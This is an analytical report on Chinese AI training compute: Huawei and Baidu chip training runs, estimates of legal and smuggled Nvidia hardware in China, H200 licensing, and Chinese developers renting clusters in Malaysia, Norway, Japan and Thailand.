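Training a model takes far more memory than running it, which requires chips to hold the model's parameters and some working data for each user. During training, chips must hold the parameters, a correction for each one, running averages of past corrections, and the intermediate results used to calculate new corrections.

Fine-tuning ERNIE 4.5 takes far more chips than storing it. Baidu's guide to training the model on Kunlun chips requires at least 112 P800s with 96 gigabytes each to fine-tune all 300 billion parameters. That is nearly 11 terabytes of memory, or about 36 bytes per parameter. LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition, needs 16 cards. Storing the model at 8 bits per parameter takes four.

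The second difficulty is slow links between chips. In Pangu Ultra's cluster, each chip could exchange 25 gigabytes a second with chips in other servers, half as much as in the H800 cluster that DeepSeek considered slow. Engineers can train a dense model over such links if they arrange the work so that only the results at the end of each stage leave a server. A sparse model, however, constantly sends tokens to experts on other chips and gets the results back. For inference, a developer can often avoid slow links by keeping each copy of the model inside a few closely connected servers.

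Chip faults disrupt training much more than serving users, because thousands of chips in a training job depend on each other. Suppose a chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A server with eight such chips has a failure about every nine months. If it is serving users, other servers can take over its requests. In a training job on 8,192 chips, something fails about every six hours and the whole job stops. ByteDance's run on Nvidia chips, which restarted over 100 times in several weeks, was interrupted at about this rate. If a less mature chip failed three times as often, engineers would have to restart the job about every two hours.

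The software is harder to assess from outside, but two dense models allow a comparison. China Telecom trained TeleChat2 on 6,144 Ascend chips at 34 per cent utilisation, while Huawei trained its model on 8,192 at more than 52 per cent. The clusters may have used different versions of the chip, but if they used the same one, the gap suggests that Huawei's engineers get about 50 per cent more work from Ascend than even a large, experienced customer does. A start-up without Huawei's help could easily do worse than China Telecom.

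Software problems can also spoil a model without stopping the training run. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, a model generates answers and then learns from the good ones. If the generation and training programs round numbers differently, the model learns from slightly wrong information, and training can become unstable. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes using the same 8-bit routines for both stages to prevent this. A developer that moves to a new chip has to check all such routines again.

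### DeepSeek's attempts to use Ascend

DeepSeek is the best-known developer said to have struggled with training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend. It could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weak software. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report and has never released a model called R2.

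The report and the account of Huawei's success with Pangu Ultra in the same year can both be true. Huawei knew its chips, designed its models around them and could fix the software itself, while DeepSeek had spent years designing its models and training software around Nvidia's chips.

In June 2026, a team in Shenzhen that included Huawei finished post-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) relies on a social media post from the Shenzhen government. According to the post, the team used at least 1,000 chips and updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The other partners were research institutes and a university campus. The team did not include DeepSeek or need its help, because anyone can download V4-Pro.

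Updating every parameter of such a large model is a demanding test of a cluster's memory and the links between its chips. Baidu's instructions imply 36 bytes per parameter, or about 58 terabytes in total, which would fill 900 chips with 64 gigabytes each or 450 with 128. The team probably chose its cluster size mainly to fit the model.

Pre-training V4-Pro would be a far larger job. The 910C combines two 910B processors, so its peak is roughly 700 trillion operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, 1,000 of them would need about a year and a half to perform the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP that the pre-training took. Post-training can take a very small share of the compute, as it did for V3, where it used 5,000 of 2.8 million GPU-hours. Feng's article does not give the length of the Shenzhen run or the quality of the resulting model, so the run shows that the software works at this size but not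 how well.

DeepSeek may try again to train on Huawei chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the company plans to use Ascend 950 chips as the core hardware for training V5, its next model. But Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek wanted the Ascend 950DTs at its Inner Mongolia site for inference and had no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek may have changed its plans between September and November, or one of the reports may be wrong. The Inner Mongolia site will not open before late 2027, so V5 would probably have to train on Ascends elsewhere.

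The plan is technically plausible. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, one supernode of 8,192 chips could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about a month and a half. DeepSeek also has a stronger reason to try than it did with R2, because the US rule on remote access now restricts its use of Nvidia chips abroad. If Huawei's chips become its "core" hardware, DeepSeek could still use Nvidia chips for research and smaller runs.

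### iFlytek, Zhipu and the overall record

Two other developers say they train on Ascend, and both have been on a US trade blacklist that makes it very hard to buy American chips legally. iFlytek, a Hefei company known for speech recognition, says it trained its Spark language models on Huawei hardware. Zhipu says the same of GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026. GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's main language models, so training it was a modest test of the hardware.

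The table includes failed and planned runs as well as completed ones.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Chip | Number of chips | Stage | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion, dense | Ascend | 8,192 | Pre-training | Technical report by the chip's designer |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion, sparse | Ascend | About 6,000 | Pre-training | Technical report by the chip's designer |
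| TeleChat2 | 115 billion, dense | Ascend | Up to 6,144 | Pre-training | Technical report |
| Xing 4 | 285 billion | Ascend 910C | 8,192 | Pre-training | Technical report |
| iFlytek Spark | Varies by version | Ascend | Unclear | Training, stage unclear | Company statements |
| GLM-Image | Far smaller than Zhipu's flagships | Ascend | Unclear | Training | Company statement |
| DeepSeek R2 | Unknown | Ascend | Unknown | Failed attempt at training | Press report with unnamed sources |
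| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, sparse | Ascend 910C | At least 1,000 | Post-training by a team in Shenzhen | Local government's post |
| DeepSeek V5 | Unknown | Ascend 950 | Unknown | Planned for 2027 | Press report |
| Baidu multimodal model, probably Qianfan-VL | Unclear | Kunlun P800 | 5,000 | Training, stage unclear | AI-generated summary in the press |
| ERNIE 5.1, "important version" | Unclear | Kunlun P800 | Unclear | Training, stage unclear | Executive's speech |

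All four runs with technical reports come from Huawei or China Telecom. Huawei designs the Ascend chips used in these runs, and the government wants China Telecom, which is state-owned, to use domestic chips. No private developer without its own chips has published a comparable report on pre-training a flagship language model on Chinese hardware. That doesn't prove Ascend is unsuitable, because these developers had better options while they could get Nvidia chips. But the companies that have trained models on Chinese chips have mostly had a reason other than performance to choose them.

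### How many chips can Chinese designers get?

Huawei shipped the most AI chips in China of any Chinese company in 2025, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, with Kunlunxin and Cambricon tied for third, according to the IDC figures in 降噪NoNoise. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs at two dies each, if Huawei could get everything else it needed.

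These numbers are large compared with what a single training run uses. Pangu Ultra's 8,192 chips would be about 4 per cent of 200,000. Matching the speed of 10,000 H200s takes about 29,000 Kunlun P800s, a quarter of the cards Kunlunxin shipped in 2025. Baidu gathered that many in April 2025, but only a few Chinese developers could do so in the same year.

The chips also have to serve users and outside customers. Baidu's executives said in August 2026 that demand for training and inference was growing and that supply might remain tight in the short term. Since 2025 Kunlunxin has delivered several P800 clusters of 10,000 cards to customers in industries such as finance, energy and manufacturing, according to 第一财经. These deliveries show that Kunlunxin can build large clusters, but they also use chips that Baidu could have trained on.

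Other suppliers have had the same trouble meeting demand. Huawei's Ascend 910 was out of stock for a time, according to 降噪NoNoise. Cambricon's contract liabilities, mostly customer payments for goods it has yet to deliver, rose from 1 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 396 million three months later. Older Ascend 910B2s were in a buyer's market in July 2026, which suggests the shortage was mainly of newer chips.

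*Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (Fan, 2025) reports that Baidu's M100 chip is for large-scale inference and its M300 is for both training and inference of very large models. The M100 went on sale in 2026 and the M300 is due in 2027, but Baidu has not published the M300's specifications, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). For now, Kunlunxin's newest product, the M100, does little to increase the supply of training chips.

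Baidu also plans to sell a supernode of 1,024 cards in 2027 and says it can support training a model with five trillion parameters. That probably means the model would fit in the supernode's memory. If such a model used 3 per cent of its parameters per token and trained on as much text as V4-Pro, 1,024 cards as fast as the P800 would take more than seven years at 35 per cent utilisation. Even if the M300 were five times as fast, Baidu would need about six of these supernodes to finish in three months.

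Manufacturing will probably limit these plans more than chip design, because the US restricts foreign factories and SMIC is struggling to expand. If Kunlunxin has to move production to SMIC, it will compete with Huawei for capacity there. The shortage of advanced memory that is holding back the Ascend 950DT is a separate bottleneck. It affects training most because training needs much more memory per model, so a chipmaker with little memory can supply many more inference customers than training clusters.

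## How much American hardware is inside China?

Chinese chip designers cannot yet supply everyone who wants to train a model, so Chinese developers still rely on the American chips already in the country. By the end of 2025, those chips had roughly the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100s. Chips that entered China unlawfully probably provided more than half of that, so the total is very uncertain.

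This stock bears only on the chip claim, because no American cloud company can stop a job on machines that a Chinese developer owns.

### Converting chips into H100 equivalents

Because the chips differ so much in speed, researchers convert them into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An A100 does 624 trillion, so it counts as 0.315 of an H100. An H20 does 296 trillion and counts as 0.15. The H800 and H200 match the H100's peak and count as one each.

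The unit doesn't account for memory, so it understates the value of the H20. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, rates the H20 as arguably better than an H100 at running models for users.

### Chips that China bought legally up to 2025

ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases uses Epoch AI's sales estimates, which are based on Nvidia's reported revenue from its China-only chips and its disclosures about earlier sales to China. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so researchers have to estimate China's share.

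| Chip | When China could buy it freely | Number bought | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 198,000 | 0.315 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to autumn 2023 | 121,000 | 0.315 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to autumn 2023 | 116,000 | 1 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips (MI250X and MI308X) | Various | 35,500 | 0.19 and 0.66 | 22,000 |
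| Total | | | | 462,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000 for the total.

The H20 accounts for nearly half of the total, but it was expensive for its computing power. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $12,000 per chip but $80,000 per H100 equivalent, so buyers were evidently paying for the H20's fast memory.

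The H800s matter most for training, and there are few of them. If the 20,000 Hopper chips that Alibaba reportedly supplies to Moonshot are H800s, they are about a sixth of all H800s sold to China.

### How many chips arrived unlawfully?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about as much computing power as the American developer xAI had at the time.

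Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first is based on indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s were diverted or went missing. Epoch assumed that such cases reveal about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and arrived at a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

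Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total in the estimate based on known cases. One is an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, but explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. The other is a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. That gap does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

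Courts have established far less than the estimate, and most of the allegations were still unproven when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026. Epoch AI links only one of the cases it lists to a plea deal. That case, which concerned a company called Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of the estimated total.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk extended this estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100 equivalents. It counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s. Correcting for this would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that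 more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100s each.

A single piece of news can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Countries sometimes record the same goods differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

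### How many H200s did China get in 2026?

Far fewer H200s reached mainland China than Washington approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and that BIS approved more than 879,000. BIS granted these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

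For months, almost none of these chips arrived. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, said only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

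ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to one of the unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Two people cited in the same story said about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

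The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. That many H200s would cost about $12 billion at $20,000 each, roughly the price ByteDance expected to pay. But AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Kessler's testimony suggests it had sold very few before then. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the sources may have overstated the number.

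The accounts also help narrow the estimate of how many licensed H200s are in the mainland. Sales of $2.4 billion would pay for about 120,000 chips, and ByteDance and Tencent alone had about 20,000. If "several" companies means five, the mainland received about 50,000.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but it also wants them to keep training competitive models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that in 2025 regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. Their policy on the H200 has been less strict. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, and that total approvals might be below 200,000. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

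Beijing then issued import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance must stay outside the mainland. It puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, while the House committee's figure for Tencent is 150,000, perhaps because that figure includes AMD chips. Companies can't easily use the chips kept outside the mainland in Hong Kong, because the city lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

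A shipment of 10,000 H200s is much smaller than the companies wanted, but it could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month. Beijing's limits therefore constrain inference much more than training, which is consistent with the instructions The Information described.

The limits have made H200s very expensive in the mainland. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October one seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, more than five times what ByteDance expected to pay, though the server price also covers other parts. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

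Chinese companies are still ordering chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders could greatly increase the stock of American hardware in China, mainly for inference, unless Beijing blocks them as it did the RTX Pro 6000D.

### How China's stock compares with American developers'

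American hardware in mainland China adds up to roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, counting legal purchases (462,000), Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips (660,000) and about 50,000 licensed H200s. With ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling, the total is just under 1 million. The low ends of all the ranges add up to 0.7 million and the high ends to 2.3 million, though the true values are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. These totals exclude chips smuggled in 2026 and still count chips that have worn out.

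Chinese-designed chips added another 904,000 H100 equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million) by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. American chips therefore provided a little over half of the country's computing power, but would have provided only about a third without the smuggled chips.

| Owner or user, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| American chips in mainland China | about 1.1 million |
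| All AI chips in mainland China | about 2 million |
| Google DeepMind (chips it used) | 1 million to 2.5 million |
| Google as a whole (chips it owned) | about 5 million |
| World | about 20 million |

The DeepMind range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which finds that OpenAI may have had slightly more. Either laboratory could therefore have used about as much computing power as all companies in China combined had at home. The Google figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

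Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from large cloud companies. These two American developers therefore depend on Western clouds for frontier training much more than Alibaba or ByteDance do.

China's official total at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, equal to about 1.6 million H100s. That is close to the estimate of 2 million, given how rough both numbers are. Some of the gap may be smuggled chips that their owners did not report.

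In a companion ChinaTalk article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need for training and for serving users. Both articles arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including capacity abroad. Their agreement is a weaker check than it looks, because Corvino assumed that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, and the plausible range is 10 to 30 per cent. At 10 per cent the total would be about 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent about 1.9 million.

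### Is China still dependent on American chips?

Evidence from finished models suggests that Chinese developers train on American chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in May 2026. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose own documents recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Many developers do not disclose their hardware, so the survey could have missed others. But Will DePue's study of traces in model parameters, which does not rely on disclosure, matched recent models from four Chinese developers to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

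The opposing view is that Washington can no longer do much about this dependence, because the chips are already in China and Chinese companies are adding their own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened. The timing alone does not show that the controls caused the increase, since Beijing had its own reasons to support chipmakers.

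Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026) reports, from IDC data, that Chinese suppliers took nearly 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025. They delivered 1.65 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count average about 0.37 of an H100 each, so these deliveries were equivalent to roughly 610,000 H100s, more than the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in that year.

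The official total rose by about 870,000 H100 equivalents in the first seven months of 2026, although hardly any licensed H200s had arrived. Unless officials changed how they count, Chinese chips and smuggled ones must account for most of the increase.

The American chips already in China cannot be taken back, but they wear out. If chips last about four years in heavy use, the A100s bought before the first controls are already due for replacement, and the last H800s will be by late 2027. Their share of the world's computing power is shrinking much faster than they are wearing out. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it triples again in 2026, their share will fall from nearly 6 per cent to about 2 per cent.

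Which view is right depends mainly on how large training runs become. A run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would occupy less than 1 per cent of the American hardware in China for a month. Chinese developers could repeat such runs for years without importing another chip. A run ten times that size would need 100,000 H200s for a month, five times as many chips as Moonshot reportedly gets from Alibaba. A run 100 times the size of V4-Pro would occupy all the American hardware in China for nearly a month, even if someone could gather it in one place.

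## How much Chinese training runs on machines abroad?

Chinese companies probably had about a third of their AI computing power outside the mainland at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes capacity abroad. Its figures for chips in the mainland add up to about 1.8 million, which leaves roughly a million elsewhere. That remainder is very rough, and public reports identify only a small part of it. It also includes capacity used for inference for foreign users, such as TikTok's. Even so, it is the strongest evidence against Chinese self-sufficiency, because several developers reportedly train their best models abroad.

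Renting this capacity was generally legal until November 2026 (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*), as long as the company renting it out had obtained the chips lawfully.

Distance is a small obstacle to training, because the developer only has to send the training text once and fetch the finished model. At about four bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro take up about 130 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over a day.

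### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Its unnamed sources said that more training had moved abroad since Washington restricted the H20 that April. The companies usually leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China.

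This is the most direct report of frontier training abroad, but it did not link any model to a specific site, so nobody can check it against a technical report. Soon after the new US rule on remote access, Eddie Wu warned that Alibaba might cut its computing target, which is consistent with the report.

ByteDance's use of foreign clouds goes back further. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, wrote that the company had "unfettered access" to GPUs through cloud companies outside China. They also counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. American cloud companies build in Malaysia too, so the Chinese share can't be inferred from that total.

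### ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia

ByteDance's largest reported cluster abroad belongs to Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the two companies were working to install about 500 Nvidia systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware.

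Aolani would own and run the machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia said ByteDance could legally use the cluster if Aolani built it in compliance with US export controls, and Aolani told Reuters that it fully adheres to the rules. The stated purpose was research and development outside China and serving ByteDance's customers worldwide. That could include training the next Seed model, but the Journal's sources did not say it would.

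The whole cluster would have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, or 8 per cent of the computing power of American chips in mainland China. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in just over three days, or one of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Hardly any Chinese developer could do the larger run at home.

Aolani may not have installed all the chips. Aolani (2026) announced in September that it would add 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 from earlier projects, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. Power does not seem to be the constraint. Racks of this type draw about 120 kilowatts each, so 500 racks need about 60 megawatts before cooling, and Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani had committed to about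 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026.

Aolani has also signed letters of intent for 500 more megawatts there from the second half of 2027. It describes the future customers only as global cloud companies and AI developers. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

### ByteDance's contract in Norway

There is better evidence for a much smaller cluster in Norway, because its landlord, the British cloud company Nscale, had to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares in New York. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan agreement that finances 2,304 B200s at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord. The agreement refers to a cloud contract with Spring, a Singaporean company.

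The number of chips comes from a filing, but neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times identified the tenant, Spring, as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that the arrangement was legal.

The original plan was more than ten times as large. In April 2025 Nscale told potential investors that it would offer ByteDance 27,000 GB200 chips in Norway, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* puts the expected contract at $2 billion and says ByteDance acknowledged the talks but indicated that the size might be overstated. ByteDance was right, at least about the first stage. The reported sizes of other planned clusters, including the one in Malaysia, may also be overstated.

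Companies such as ByteDance were to use Nscale's chips to train and operate their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). Nscale's cluster in Glomfjord, Norway, is big enough for that, since it is about the size of the one Will DePue estimated was used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It is unknown whether ByteDance has trained a flagship model there.

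Spring paid Nscale about $24 million in 2025. ByteDance had reportedly told suppliers that it planned to spend up to $7 billion that year on access to Nvidia chips. If it spent at least a tenth of that, Nscale received less than 4 per cent of the money. Most of the other companies that rent computing capacity to ByteDance have never had to publish a loan agreement.

Nscale also serves ByteDance in Iceland. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under the November rule, Nscale needs a US licence to continue in either country. *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (中财网, 2026) reports that the Australian bank Macquarie has lent $332 million tied to this business and can demand early repayment if the rule ends it. Nscale says it could find other customers.

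### Tencent in Japan and Indonesia

Tencent's best-known Asian supplier of computing power is Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from data analysis into renting out AI chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to much of Datasection's roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips through contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Datasection's first large site is in Osaka. The rental was legal at the time. Tencent has not linked the chips to any particular Hunyuan model.

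Fifteen thousand Blackwells have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s. That is nearly four times the power of the H200s Tencent had received in mainland China by August 2026, so renting in Osaka was evidently the easier way to get good chips.

Tencent has since turned to Nscale as well, and plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays another Financial Times report. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the Chinese deals are at different stages and that Nscale's talks with Alibaba had not led to a final agreement. Neither outlet says what the Indonesian chips are for. Tencent would now need a US licence to use them.

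### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It has drawn more attention to this trade than any other provider. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It is not publicly known which of Megaspeed's Chinese customers train models in those data centres.

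Investigators want to know whether some of Megaspeed's chips left the region for China. Renting out chips in Malaysia was legal, but sending them to the mainland would violate US controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) gives a timeline based on a statement by two US departments. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over and is leading a criminal investigation.

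Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have travelled further. *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, had re-exported any chips.

The US government has since put SpeedMatrix on a trade blacklist. DayOne, a data-centre company, cut ties with it as a result, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

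The audit could change the estimates of computing power both in China and abroad, because Epoch AI's smuggling figure relies heavily on Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 missing chips. Each chip found in a Malaysian data center would count as legal capacity abroad instead of smuggled stock in China, though a Chinese developer may have been using it in either place.

### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 in Thailand?

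On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and Quartz quotes him as adding "likely to train its AI models". Buying the servers would have required a US licence, but using someone else's in Thailand was probably legal. Kratsios did not say whose servers Moonshot used in Thailand or how many chips were involved.

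Some accounts overstate Kratsios's claim. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* reports that he said Moonshot trained K3 at a data centre in Thailand. His post said only "likely" and referred to Moonshot's models in general.

Press reports support the claim about Blackwell chips better than the claim about Thailand. Three people told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, which draws on the same report, Moonshot used chips held by two Chinese companies. Neither had enough for the whole job, so Moonshot's engineers had to connect eight-chip servers in different data centres. This arrangement would explain why K3's design limits traffic between chips.

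But this arrangement differs from the one in Kratsios's post. Nvidia builds the GB300 into racks of 72 chips, not servers of eight. Tom's Hardware also treats the two companies' chips as having evaded China's import controls, which would put them in mainland China. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used several suppliers. The person who confirmed Moonshot's access to Blackwells in Southeast Asia did not say that Moonshot trained K3 there.

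Neither Kratsios nor any US agency has published evidence for the Thai claim. Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and Moonshot's report on K3 does not mention where the training took place. The Bureau of Industry and Security told The Information in July that it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips. DePue's traces can't show where the training took place, because a Blackwell chip leaves the same pattern wherever it runs.

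### Have Chinese developers trained on American-owned clouds?

American cloud companies have had Chinese customers for years, but most of the evidence concerns small purchases. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents in August 2024 and found at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, four of which named Amazon's cloud. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips, and Sichuan University wanted 40 million tokens from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

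At $2 per GPU-hour, the amount Shenzhen University spent would buy about 14,000 GPU-hours, or half a per cent of what DeepSeek used for V3. Sichuan University was paying to use a finished model, not to rent chips for training. The buyers in these documents were universities and research institutes, and none of the purchases could have produced a frontier model. Amazon said it complied with US law, which did not restrict remote access at the time.

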